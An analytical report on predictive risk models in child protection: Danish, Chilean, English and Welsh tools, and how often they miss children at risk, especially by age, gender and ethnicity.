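Any 17-year-old reported for the first time over an ordinary concern, such as skipping school, would get the teenager's 0.155. In use, the tool would therefore give this 17-year-old a score of 8 and the newborn a 4, a wider gap than the audit's 8 and 6.

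For a child with no history and a report outside the three severe types, age is the only thing left to distinguish one case from another. The formula gives these scores:

| Age at first report | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 to 8 | 3 |
| 9 to 11 | 4 |
| 12 to 13 | 5 |
| 14 | 6 |
| 15 to 16 | 7 |
| 17 | 8 |

Neglect is not one of the severe types. Any child under five who is reported for neglect and has no earlier council records gets the lowest possible score.

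The scores are also easy to misread. In this kind of regression, the starting value, 0.1175, is roughly the share of training cases that had the outcome, so the sum roughly estimates a child's chance of having it. A score of 8 corresponds to a chance of 14.5% to 18.6%, not much above the 12% average. Hansen and colleagues warn that a social worker could mistake the score for a probability of maltreatment.

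For ordinary first reports about children aged three or younger, the formula gives a result below zero, which is impossible if the result is read as a probability. If even a few of those children had the outcome, the formula underestimates the group's risk, and an auditor can prove this without seeing any records. The ranking could still be right, because these children might have the lowest true probability of the outcome, as the label measures it.

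### Why age weighs so much

Hansen and colleagues found no research suggesting that older children are at greater risk of maltreatment. They attribute the tool's weight on age mainly to its training data, which covered only children who had already been reported. Danish authorities receive more notifications about older children (a rank correlation of 0.7 between age and the number of notifications) and place more of them outside the home (0.97). Younger children may lack the words to say what is happening to them, so fewer notifications do not mean less maltreatment.

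That explanation is incomplete, because a larger number of notifications about teenagers would not by itself give age any weight. If 12% of notifications about toddlers and 12% of those about teenagers led to one of the outcomes, age would get no weight in the regression, however many more notifications concerned teenagers. The positive weight means that notifications about older children were more often followed by a placement, a severe notification or a preventive measure. The older children may have needed more help, or councils may act more readily on a teenager's visible problems than on an infant's less visible ones, and the formula is consistent with both explanations.

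The auditors suggest adding children whom nobody has reported to the training data, as examples of children who are not maltreated. This would probably reduce the weight on age, since very few unreported children of any age have one of the outcomes. But it would also label children as not maltreated when nobody had noticed their maltreatment. By the auditors' own argument, many of those children are very young, so the tool would be trained on the mistake the auditors want to correct.

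A better label and a more flexible formula would each help more. With a single weight for age, estimated risk can only rise or fall steadily from birth to 18. If infants and teenagers were both at higher risk than eight-year-olds, the formula could not represent that pattern.

### What a formula alone can show about missed cases

The auditors used counterfactual simulation, in which they described an invented child, changed one characteristic, held everything else constant and compared the scores. This method suits cases where an auditor can query a model but privacy rules prevent access to the data. For a formula as simple as this one, the result is exact and holds for every child, so critics can't object that the sample was too small, as they can with the Leicestershire comparisons by gender and area deprivation.

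This is evidence that the tool treats children differently by age, which the auditors regard as discrimination because age is a protected characteristic. It is not a false negative rate (FNR). Calculating one would require a threshold, which Decision Support doesn't have, and the scores of the children of each age who went on to have the outcome.

If a council gave priority to scores of 8 and above, a newborn would reach 8 with a report of physical abuse and one earlier notification in the past 90 days (−0.0354 + 0.1485 + 0.0116 + 0.0327 = 0.157). The tool would miss few of the newborns who later went into care if most had records like that, but nearly all of them if most had only a first report of neglect. An auditor couldn't tell from the formula alone which was true in Denmark and would need the children's records.

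The records could still hide mistakes. If a council takes no action on a low-scoring child, the outcome that would show its mistake may never occur, and the case then counts as a correct low score. A high score may persuade a social worker to arrange a placement, which then confirms the score. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation.

### The other flaws in the audit

Some of the audit's remaining criticisms matter less than the one about age. The developers standardised their features before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set influenced the averages used in training. The auditors cite research in which this general kind of error inflated the AUC by up to 0.35, but the effect here was probably tiny. With about 120,000 records, the averages would hardly change, and rescaling a feature does not alter the predictions of an ordinary regression, though it can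 slightly affect which features the Lasso keeps. The auditors found no performance figure for the model that social workers tried in the pilot, only an AUC of 0.749 for an earlier version and one of about 0.84 for its successor.

They also object that abuse, crime and parental substance abuse appear both as features and in the label. If the notification under assessment could count as its own outcome, the model would be predicting one of its own inputs. That seems not to have happened, because every abuse notification would then have had the outcome, and the weight on the abuse feature would be far larger than 0.15. The model still uses one severe notification to predict another, so it partly forecasts how often people will report a family again.

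A placement in the past year has a negative weight, but it also counts towards the positive weight for the past five years. Together, the two weights raise the result by 0.027, almost as much as an older placement does.

### The developers' later version

The developers had already changed their approach to age before the audit appeared in June 2024. According to *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), the project description from TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, the Aarhus research centre behind the tool, the new model predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home within twelve months. The developers then correct the score for age, so a score of 10 means the child is among the 10% at highest risk in their age group. According to the audit, it was unknown whether the new version had dealt with age.

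Ranking children within age groups avoids absurd comparisons between truants and newborns, but it does not equalise missed cases. Suppose a council received 1,000 notifications about babies and 1,000 about teenagers, and 40 of the babies and 120 of the teenagers later went into care. In each group, 100 children would score 10. Even a perfect ranking would give that score to all 40 babies who went into care but miss 20 of the 120 teenagers.

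Placement is a narrower outcome than the old label, and the developers concede that there is much more to a child's wellbeing. They therefore checked the scores against other records and found that children with high scores had, on average, more school absence, more psychiatric and physical diagnoses, worse teeth and more involvement in crime. They also say they tested for bias by age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and that the model does not use the last three as inputs. Hansen and colleagues reply that the developers gave no evidence for their claims about gender and ethnicity, and had themselves noted very skewed predictions by socioeconomic class.

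In July 2024 the team published its models in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024). The team analysed 195,639 referrals of 102,309 children and reported an AUC above 0.87 for predicting removal from the home. That is much higher than the earlier 0.749, but the two figures concern different outcomes.

No social worker has used the later version on a real case. The team planned a trial, but independent legal experts doubted it would be lawful. The model uses the same set of facts about every family, so in minor cases it might collect more information than the case justified. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) records that the law firm Poul Schmith disagreed and saw no need to change the tool. The team cancelled the trial as a precaution,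 partly because it could not resolve the question before a new Children's Act took effect.

*Lessons learned from a sandbox experiment* (Nirmalarajan and Berg, 2024) describes how social workers tried the tool on fictional cases in a simulated setting. The project ended on 31 December 2024, according to *Underretninger, forebyggende foranstaltninger og anbringelser 2015-2023* (Toft, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), and no council appears to have revived it by late 2026. The pressure from notifications that lay behind the project has grown, with about 165,000 made in 2023. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to develop such algorithms for child protection services and found that the organisations had cancelled, paused or substantially changed every one.

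### What staff do with a low score

A low score leads to a missed case only if the people who see it act on it. *Developing a statistical model for assessment of referrals of children at risk* (2022), the developers' article on the first pilot, describes a test of whether they do. Thirteen social workers rated the risk in each case, saw the tool's score, and then rated the case again.

The most striking disagreement concerned a two-year-old reported on suspicion of neglect. The social worker gave the child a 9 and kept to it when the tool gave a 1. The formula fully explains the 1, since −0.0354 + 2 × 0.0112 = −0.013, and any earlier notification, intervention or placement would have raised the score to at least 2.

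The opposite happened with a 16-year-old reported for a crime. The tool gave a score of 10, and the social worker raised their initial rating from 4 to 8. Under the formula, a first report of this kind scores 9, and one earlier notification in the past 90 days raises the score to 10.

In the pilot, social workers changed their rating in 21% of cases after seeing the score, which Hansen and colleagues take as a sign of some trust in the tool. The figure is weak evidence about missed cases because it combines ratings that went up with ratings that went down. The developers also point out that the pilot took place after ordinary casework was over, so the changes did not affect what happened to any child. A social worker with a live case might be more cautious about a low score, or might rely on it to get through the day's notifications.

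Evidence from live cases comes from the United States. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings at which child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports to investigate. The meetings covered 207 reports, and the county randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Staff looked at it only after discussing the case and reaching a first view.

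Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by arguing that the tool relied too much on a family's history. When one report received a score of 1, lower than they had expected, they said there was probably no history. That was a sensible interpretation, because the model used past records and none of the details of the current report.

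The danger of missing a case arises when a low score agrees with the staff's view. When a team had already decided against an investigation and then saw a low score, it treated the matter as settled. Eiermann and colleagues observed nobody questioning a score that matched the team's own view. A first report about a young child is likely to get a low score because of the lack of history, so the tool provides no independent check in the very cases where the team might also have too little information.

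Only two decisions changed because of a score, and both times a high score (16 and 20) led staff to follow up a report they had meant to close. A regression found no significant link between scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Its 95% interval is consistent with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than 60% or increasing them by nearly 80%. The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and staff knew researchers were recording them.

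Decisions about which reports to investigate strongly affect how many cases are missed. According to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, most children whom US authorities confirm as victims of maltreatment for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Scores did change what happened to children in a larger trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Little changed for children at lower predicted risk.

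If that pattern held elsewhere, a wrongly low score would rarely stop staff from helping a child they already meant to help, but the child would miss the extra attention that a high score brings. If Danish staff had responded to the 2018 formula in the same way, much of that attention would have gone to teenagers, and the response to a two-year-old reported for neglect would have depended, as before, on the social worker's judgement.

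## A national childhood alert system in Latin America

One Latin American country scores children every month, whether or not anybody has reported a concern about them, whereas Danish councils scored a child only after a report. Local childhood offices receive a list of the children with the highest scores. Eticas, a Spanish auditing firm, audited the model behind these lists in 2019 and 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. The findings first appeared in July 2026 in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), which summarises them without naming the country.

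The system in the anonymised audit is almost certainly Chile's *Sistema Alerta Niñez*, or Child Alert System. In *The Child Alert System*, Valderrama (2021) used documents obtained under Chile's transparency law to describe a model with 280 variables from seven sources, built on the records of 3,928,865 children. The audit lists the same number of variables and sources, and 3.9 million children. Ministry officials also told Valderrama that Eticas was auditing the system with money from the Inter-American Development Bank. Identifying the system is useful because its developers, from Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University and New Zealand's Auckland University of Technology, had published miss rates that are missing from the audit summary.

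### The outcome behind the score

The system's stated purpose is to find children whose rights are at risk, but its model is trained to predict only whether the authorities will remove a child from the family within two years. The developers tried five outcomes from the child protection agency's records and chose removal because the model predicted it best. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that many children suffer serious harm but are not removed, because capacity is limited, a judge decides otherwise or the case never reaches the agency.

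The developers checked whether the top 5% of scores also included the children who died, from any cause, in the following two years, and the results give the objection some support. Among four- and five-year-olds, the top 5% included 69% of the children the authorities removed but only 4.8% of those who died, about what a random 5% would include. Among children of 14 and 15, it included 25% of those who died. This is a harsh test, because illness probably caused many of these deaths and welfare records can hardly predict illness.

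### Why an AUC of 0.94 leaves out 27% of cases

The model's headline figure was an AUC of 0.94. The system suggested alerts for children in the top 5% of scores, and at that threshold the model missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later removed. With about 3 removals per 1,000 children, the counts for all 3.9 million would be roughly as follows:

| | Later removed | Not removed | Total |
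|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

About one in 23 flagged children is a true case, and about one in 1,200 unflagged children is a missed case.

On average, a child whom the authorities later removed had a higher score than 94% of the other children. The remaining 6% sounds small, but 6% of 3.9 million is about 233,000 children, which is more than the list can hold. Most of the true cases rank far above this average, and a minority rank far below it. If *a* is the average share of other children who outrank a case on the list, and *b* is the same share for a missed case, then

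0.73*a* + 0.27*b* = 0.06.

A case on the list can have at most 4.8% of the other children ranked above it, so *b*, the average share of other children ranked above a missed case, must lie between 9% and 22%. This means the average missed child has between 360,000 and 860,000 other children ranked above them. That position counts as a fairly good ranking in the AUC, even though the child gets no alert.

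The AUC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones no office would use. The part of the curve that corresponds to flagging 5% of children or fewer contributes at most 0.035 of the 0.94. The rest comes from thresholds that would give the offices lists of hundreds of thousands or millions of children.

The AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard aren't quite right to attribute the high AUC partly to the outcome's rarity. Rarity lowers precision, but it should make a low miss rate easier to achieve here, because a list of 195,000 has about 17 places for every true case. The model still misses more than a quarter of those cases. The auditors have a stronger case when they warn that a caseworker may read an AUC of 0.94 as "94 percent accurate" and set aside a child without a flag. Accuracy would be a poor guide anyway, since a tool that flagged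 nobody would be right about 99.7% of these children.

The miss rate in daily use is probably higher than 27%. Because the offices aim to prevent harm, their lists exclude children who are already in the courts or the child protection network. But records of the child's or family's past contact with the agency are among the model's best predictors. When the developers removed them, recall fell from 69% to 40% for children under four, and from 78% to 63% for those aged 14 and 15. The model therefore has much less information about children with no such history, who are the ones the offices are supposed to find. The offices also work down the list in order, with each case manager handling about 40 cases, so they may run out of capacity long before the end.

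Some of the children the model misses may still reach a pilot office by another route. In November 2020, about 57% of the children the offices were helping came through the model, 32% through a national programme that follows children from pregnancy, and 11% through alerts from local professionals.

### Being flagged less often and being missed more often

Galdon Clavell and Magaard used Aequitas on the test data to measure how often the model flagged different groups. Each figure is a disparity ratio, which is the share of one group that the model flagged divided by the share of a reference group that it flagged.

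| Group | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Ages 0 to 3 | 0.77 |
| Ages 14 to 17 | 1.8 |
| National citizens, compared with foreign children | 1.62 |
| Indigenous children | 1.0 |
| Non-indigenous children | 0.78 |
| Mother on record, compared with no information | 2.2 |
| Father on record, compared with no information | 0.35 |

The model flagged the oldest children about 2.3 times as often as the youngest (1.8 / 0.77). It flagged indigenous children more often than others, although the developers left indigenous status out of it. Predicted risk rose as the municipality's income and the parents' education fell, and children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high score.

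None of these ratios is a false negative rate (FNR). To turn one into the other, an auditor can use the fact that there are two ways to calculate the share of a group who are true positives. It equals the share flagged times the precision, and it also equals the base rate times the recall. Therefore

FNR = 1 − (share flagged × precision) / base rate.

Suppose a tool flags 4,000 of 100,000 toddlers and 9,000 of 100,000 teenagers, roughly the ratio in the audit. These invented examples have the same flags but very different missed cases:

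| Example | Toddlers with the outcome | Toddlers caught | Toddlers' FNR | Teenagers with the outcome | Teenagers caught | Teenagers' FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal misses | 200 | 146 | 0.27 | 450 | 329 | 0.27 |
| Toddlers missed more | 400 | 146 | 0.64 | 450 | 329 | 0.27 |
| Teenagers missed more | 200 | 146 | 0.27 | 900 | 450 | 0.50 |

The auditors did not publish how many children in each group had the outcome or how many of those children the model flagged, though both numbers would have been in the test data. They did publish error comparisons for Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Its false negative disparity was 1.43 for women aged 18 to 39 and 1.32 for women aged 40 to 59, both above the auditors' limit of 1.25.

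For the child alert system, the developers' tests fill the gap for age. With the single model for all ages and a 5% threshold, the results were:

| Age | Recall | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| 6 to 13 | 0.743 | 0.257 |
| 14 to 15 | 0.775 | 0.225 |

The model therefore flags the youngest children less often and misses them more often, but the gap in misses is much smaller than the gap in flags. It missed toddlers about 1.4 times as often as young teenagers. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If removal were equally common at every age, the test data would contain about 980 toddlers and 500 young teenagers with that outcome, and the gap of nine percentage points would be more than three times its standard error.

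Part of the age difference may come from the label. According to Valderrama, the version of the label that the model predicted best also counted youth custody, which applies to teenagers but not toddlers. Ranking toddlers and teenagers on one list probably contributes too. A separate model for children under four, with its own top 5%, had a recall of 0.744 instead of 0.685. Its AUC was barely higher (0.949 against 0.942), so most of the improvement in recall probably comes from ranking toddlers separately.

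Among children whom the authorities later removed, the developers found that the model caught a larger share of the poorer children than of the better-off ones. They attributed this to poorer families having more contact with public services, and so more information in their records. The model therefore flags poor children more often and misses them less often, at least when removal is the measure. The size of the difference is uncertain because many children had no income classification on file.

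The nationality ratio cannot be converted without better records. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so the data probably under-represent them. If a child's removal never reaches the linked file, the audit will not count that child as a missed case.

Neither source compares girls' miss rates with boys'. Valderrama asked the ministry for the sex, age and socioeconomic level of the children it was handling through the system, and the ministry refused, saying the figures might identify individuals.

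### Children whom the model never trained on

The model scores 16- and 17-year-olds, but the developers trained and tested it only on children aged 15 or under, because they needed to follow every child for two years after 30 June 2016. Contact with the child protection agency ends at 18, and anyone already 16 on that date would have reached that age before the two years were up.

The ministry wanted scores for everyone under 18, so the developers recommended using the same model for 16- and 17-year-olds, assuming that their risk factors were similar enough to those of 14- and 15-year-olds. That may be true, but the test data contained nobody over 15, so the assumption could not be checked and there is no AUC or miss rate for the older group. The audit's ratio for "ages 14 to 17" therefore presumably describes only 14- and 15-year-olds.

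The model estimates the chance of removal over two years, but a child of seventeen and a half can enter the child protection system only during the next six months. Scores based on younger teenagers will therefore tend to be too high for this group, and may move older teenagers up the list ahead of younger children. The developers could have tested their assumption by following 16-year-olds for one year and comparing the results with the scores.

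The developers also excluded children without any parental information from training and testing, yet the system scores these children every month. The model replaces missing values with zero, so a mother's unrecorded problems count as no problems. Of the 280 variables, 40 describe mothers and 15 describe fathers, and children with a mother on record are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those without. A child with no parent on record will therefore probably get a low score, whatever the child's circumstances.

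Galdon Clavell and Magaard also criticise the large weights on rare variables, such as substance abuse by the mother (0.3% of children) and mental disability in the mother (almost none). They recommend removing these variables from the model and handling them with explicit rules and reserved places. The case for removal is stronger for disability. The training set of 2.6 million children includes nearly 7,900 whose mothers abuse substances, which is enough to estimate a weight, though perhaps not a precise one.

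### An audit without publication

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. Its recommendations included telling users what the model actually predicts and checking its performance for each group. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of them, and assume the system is still running. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned algorithms, Chile's ministry rejected an external audit that found the system relied on measures of poverty rather than safety.

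Chile's risk-targeting instrument remains part of the national child protection information system under Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026), a resolution published in March 2026. Defensoría de la Niñez's *Balance inicial a la implementación de las Oficinas Locales de la Niñez* (2025), a review by the country's children's ombudsman, dates the decree on the instrument to February 2023. The local offices had grown from 12 pilot municipalities to 276 by the end of 2024, covering 3,585,069 children. It is unclear whether the instrument still uses the 2019 model. CSDA, the university centre in Auckland that helped to build that model, describes it as a proof of concept in *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*.

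Eticas has an interest in how people read its findings. It sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, as the paper discloses. The paper's main recommendation is that funders require independent evaluation, which would create more work for firms like Eticas. Eticas had also warned publicly, before the audit, that the system would detect poverty. The developers' own tests give nearly the same AUC and recall, so this is no reason to doubt the figures, but the interpretation needs care. An accurate model would also give poorer children higher scores if the authorities remove poorer children more often, and the developers found that the authorities do.

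Few outside evaluations of similar tools exist in the region. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 audit by Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda of a system in Salta, Argentina, that predicted teenage pregnancy. The auditors, from the University of Buenos Aires, reconstructed the published method and found contaminated training data and a biased database. GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, has assessed more than a dozen Chilean public models for bias and transparency, but it publishes summaries rather than full audits. It helped to build the child alert model.

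Tools that rely on professional judgement have little more evidence to support them. Contreras and Orchard (2026), in *Evidencia que protege*, reviewed instruments for predicting repeated maltreatment and found that most Latin American countries had none. Uruguay had a model, but they found no study that had tested it. They warn that models built on administrative data may overestimate risk for indigenous people and ethnic minorities, and recommend PROTEGE, a structured guide for professionals that their own university is developing with Chile's child protection service. Nobody has tested the predictive value of the checklist the service uses in the meantime.

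## Models built on social care records in England and Wales

Models that researchers built for four English councils missed about 80% of the children at risk, whereas the Latin American alert model missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later removed from their families. The model in a later Welsh study ranked children fairly well. That study also compared results for girls and boys, so readers can compare any gap between them with the misses common to both.

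### The What Works pilot

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, spent 18 months on the English pilot and published its report in September 2020. A later summary, *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021), reports that practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict. Most of the eight outcomes involved a case becoming more serious. One model predicted whether a child would become looked after (enter the council's care) within a year of an assessment. Another predicted whether a family that had finished Early Help would be referred to statutory services within 12 months. Like the Leicestershire and Danish labels, these outcomes are largely records of agency decisions.

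The councils supplied three to seven years of data, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. The team built models with and without text from social workers' reports. They also tested the effect of using only historical data, as a council would have to do in practice. Community Care describes four versions for each outcome, which would make 32 models, but Clayton and colleagues count 24.

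Seven of the eight outcomes happened in 2% to 7% of cases, and the other in 17%. For outcomes this rare, the team preferred average precision to the AUC. To calculate it, an analyst goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision so far each time a child with the outcome appears, and averages those figures. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the base rate, which here is between 0.02 and 0.17. The team decided in advance that a model would succeed if its average precision was above 0.65, and none did. Ten models had an AUC above 0.65, which the team attributed to how easy it was to recognise children who were not at risk.

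On average, the models missed four in five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. If an outcome happens to 50 of 1,000 children, a model with these error rates would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40. Among the 975 unflagged children, 4.1% would still have the outcome, compared with 5% of all 1,000. A social worker would therefore learn almost nothing when a child was not flagged, and the team feared that the lack of a flag would discourage staff from pursuing valid concerns.

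Clayton and colleagues advise users to consider whether such predictions are any better than guessing. On these averages they are, since flags were right 40% of the time, compared with at most 17% for random flags. The 80% miss rate depends on the threshold. As in Leicestershire, a lower threshold would have found more children but produced more false alarms. The average precision scores are stronger evidence against the models than the miss rate, because they cover every threshold.

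Adding text written by social workers improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, the organisation's director, had expected the text to help, and thought that changes in staff, systems and practice had made it an unstable predictor. These mixed results give less reason to hope that case notes could supply what Leicestershire's school records lacked.

### What equal misses would have been worth

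In their summary, Clayton and colleagues give no error rates by gender, age, ethnicity or deprivation, although they tell councils to ask any supplier about bias against particular groups. Comparing error rates would have needed a lot of data because the outcomes are so rare. If a council had 5,000 test cases and 4% had the outcome, that would be about 100 girls and 100 boys. If the model missed about 80% of them, the miss rates for girls and boys would have to differ by around 16 percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference four times in five.

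Even a large gap between boys and girls would matter less than the number of children missed overall. If the model missed 75 of the 100 boys and 85 of the 100 girls, a council that lowered the girls' miss rate to match the boys' would identify 10 more girls and still miss 150 of the 200 children.

The London borough of Hackney dropped its Early Help profiling system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". What Works for Children's Social Care has since merged with the Early Intervention Foundation, and their joint website lists the ethics review by Leslie and colleagues as legacy content. Councils can still build such tools, and the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) covers the work from defining the problem to retiring the tool.

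### The Welsh mental health models

In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025) wanted to help social workers decide whom to refer to child and adolescent mental health services (CAMHS). They used the SAIL Databank, a national store of de-identified Welsh records, to link 18 health, education and social care datasets. The data covered 26,820 young people who had been in contact with social care and were aged 10 to 17 at some time between 2013 and 2020.

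A young person had the outcome if the social care census recorded a diagnosis by a doctor, treatment by CAMHS or a place on the CAMHS waiting list. In total, 5,303 young people (19.8%) had the outcome. The rate was 21.3% for boys and 18.4% for girls.

The best of five models used gradient boosting, the tree-building method that Leicestershire used for its some-action model. Its AUC was 0.75. The area under its precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, was 0.47, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing. The result is respectable, but it would have fallen short of the 0.65 required in the English pilot, even though the Welsh outcome was more common.

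In every group, the gradient boosting model flagged few young people and missed many who had the outcome. The simpler logistic regression caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Much of this difference probably arises because the team gave young people who had the outcome about four times as much weight as those who did not when fitting the logistic regression. The software library has no such option for gradient boosting. The weighting multiplies the odds the logistic regression gives everyone by about four, so a person whose true risk is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) gets a score of about 50%. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the logistic regression would therefore flag people at a true risk of about 20% or more, and the gradient boosting model only those above 50%. Using these cut-offs amounts to treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm in the logistic regression and as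 equally bad in the gradient boosting model.

### Equalised odds and predictive parity

Crowley and colleagues checked fairness with two standards, each of which requires two rates to be the same in every group.

- **Equalised odds** compares the true positive rate, which is another name for recall, and the true negative rate, the share of children without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. Equal true positive rates mean equal false negative rates.
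- **Predictive parity** compares the positive predictive value, which is another name for precision, and the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged children who do not have the outcome. The negative predictive value is one minus the false omission rate.

Equalised odds compares how often a model is right for children with the same outcome, while predictive parity compares how often staff can rely on its output. A model can't meet both standards when base rates differ, unless its predictions are perfect. At the Welsh base rates, a model with a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 70% for both genders would have different precision for boys and girls. Among 1,000 boys, it would correctly flag 149 of the 213 with a problem and wrongly flag 236 others, a precision of 39%. Among 1,000 girls, it would correctly flag 129 of the 184 with a problem and wrongly flag 245 others,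 a precision of 35%. The model would satisfy equalised odds but miss predictive parity by four percentage points.

The true negative rate and the negative predictive value are weak tests here, because a model that flagged nobody would have a true negative rate of 100% in every group and a negative predictive value of about 80% while missing every case. The gradient boosting model had similar results across groups on both measures, but a model that flags so few people would produce that similarity almost automatically.

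### Girls and boys in the Welsh data

Both models had a higher true positive rate and precision for boys, and a higher true negative rate and negative predictive value for girls. Crowley and colleagues call the difference in true positive rates slight. They attribute part of it to the boys' higher base rate and think bias in the models probably contributes too.

Accurate scores would tend to produce all four differences in these directions, so the directions alone are no evidence of bias. A simple calculation shows the likely size. Assume that the scores of young people with and without a problem follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model ranks each gender with an AUC of 0.75. If the scores are accurate, the base rates then determine how many cases the model misses at each threshold:

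| Flag when estimated risk exceeds | Missed, everyone | Missed, boys | Missed, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 81% | 86% |
| 20% | 32% | 28% | 35% |

These figures illustrate the effect of base rates and are not the study's measurements. The gender gap in the miss rate is five to seven percentage points, while the choice of threshold changes the miss rate by about 50 points. A council using the higher threshold would therefore reduce missed cases among girls far more by lowering it than by equalising the miss rates for girls and boys. Crowley and colleagues also recommend refining the thresholds so that the models find more cases.

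The audit used a single test set containing a fifth of the data, with about 530 boys and 530 girls who had the outcome. A test set of this size can reliably detect a gap between boys and girls of about six points, slightly more than the five-point gap at the higher threshold. The team had already used ten-fold cross-validation to measure the AUC. Using those predictions for the audit would have covered all 5,303 young people with the outcome and reduced the smallest detectable gap to about three points.

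The model also used gender as an input, and being a boy raised the score. The team has published the trained logistic regression, so an outsider could score two invented children who differ only in gender, as the Danish auditors did with age.

### No Black child identified

The gradient boosting model had a true positive rate of 0 for Black children. Only 45 Black children in the whole cohort had the outcome, so the test set would have contained about nine. If the model caught 16% of cases in every group, as in the calculation above, it would miss all nine about one time in five by chance. The result is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 28%. Nine cases are too few to show either that the model never identifies Black children or that it treats them the same as others.

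Both models were also worse at identifying Asian children and children of mixed ethnicity. A lower base rate may explain part of the shortfall for Asian children, 11.5% of whom had the outcome, compared with 20.2% of white children. It can't explain the shortfall for children of mixed ethnicity, whose rate was 20.0%, but that shortfall could be due to chance because only about 28 of them in the test set had the outcome.

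### The age gap that the study did not measure

The team compared error rates only by gender and ethnicity, which it considered salient, but the gap between age groups is likely to be bigger. The outcome was recorded for 15.5% of those aged 10 to 12 and 24.9% of those aged 13 to 15. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a 50% threshold would miss about 90% of cases in the younger group and 75% in the older. Age was the most influential input to the gradient boosting model, so the model probably ranks people less well within an age band than across the whole cohort, and the real miss rates could be higher in both groups.

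### Need that nobody referred

The census recorded a problem only if someone noticed it, referred the child and got the referral accepted, or if a doctor made a diagnosis. A child whose depression nobody noticed counts as healthy in the Welsh data, as does a child whom CAMHS turned away without a diagnosis. The audit therefore counts flagging either child as a false alarm and not flagging them as a correct decision.

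Such children may be common. Parkin and Massou, two members of the Welsh team, write that many young people with social care contact have unrecognised mental health problems. Coughlan (2026), in *Mental health contacts and referrals of children and young people in England*, found high levels of need among young people with social work involvement, only some of whom were in contact with mental health services. The National Children's Bureau's undated release *Children in most need of specialist mental health support often turned away* reports that NHS services are more likely to reject children with current social work involvement than their peers, and that children from the most deprived areas are twice as likely to be rejected as those from the least deprived.

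If Welsh services behave similarly, the label misses more need among poorer children than among others. In the Welsh cohort, 19.4% of children eligible for free school meals had a recorded problem, compared with 21.1% of the others. Poorer children could have slightly less need or less success in getting help, and the records don't show which.

The same doubt applies to the gender comparison. If 250 of every 1,000 boys and 250 of every 1,000 girls really had a problem, the records would be missing 37 of those boys and 66 of those girls, and the audit would count them all as healthy. The false negative rate covers only young people whom services found without the model's help, but a tool for prompting referrals would be most useful for those whom services missed.

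The way the team assembled the records may also lower the risk scores of children who missed dental checks or immunisations. For young people with a problem, the team used only information from before the first record of that problem. For everyone else, it used everything up to their last social care record, and it marked many risk factors as present if they had ever occurred. Those without a recorded problem may therefore have had more time to miss a check or immunisation. This could explain the surprising finding that missing such care was associated with a lower risk. A social worker using the model would be more concerned about a child who had never seen a dentist.

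### Children under ten

Of the 46,744 Welsh children with social care contact, the team excluded 17,992 (38%) because they were under ten. The census records mental health problems only from the age of ten, so younger children cannot be counted as having the outcome even if they have such problems. The false negative rate for under-tens therefore cannot be calculated, even with a better model or a larger sample.

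A council could still enter an eight-year-old's details and get a score. Gradient boosting splits children into groups at particular ages, so it would treat an eight-year-old like the youngest children in its training data, who had a lower rate of recorded problems than the whole cohort. The score would probably be low, and nobody could check whether it was right.

Crowley and colleagues describe their models as prototypes. They plan to refine and test them on CADRE, a new database that will link health, education and social care records and include anonymised clinical notes. Those notes might provide a label for younger children whose doctors recorded the problem.

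## School risk tools in England and Wisconsin

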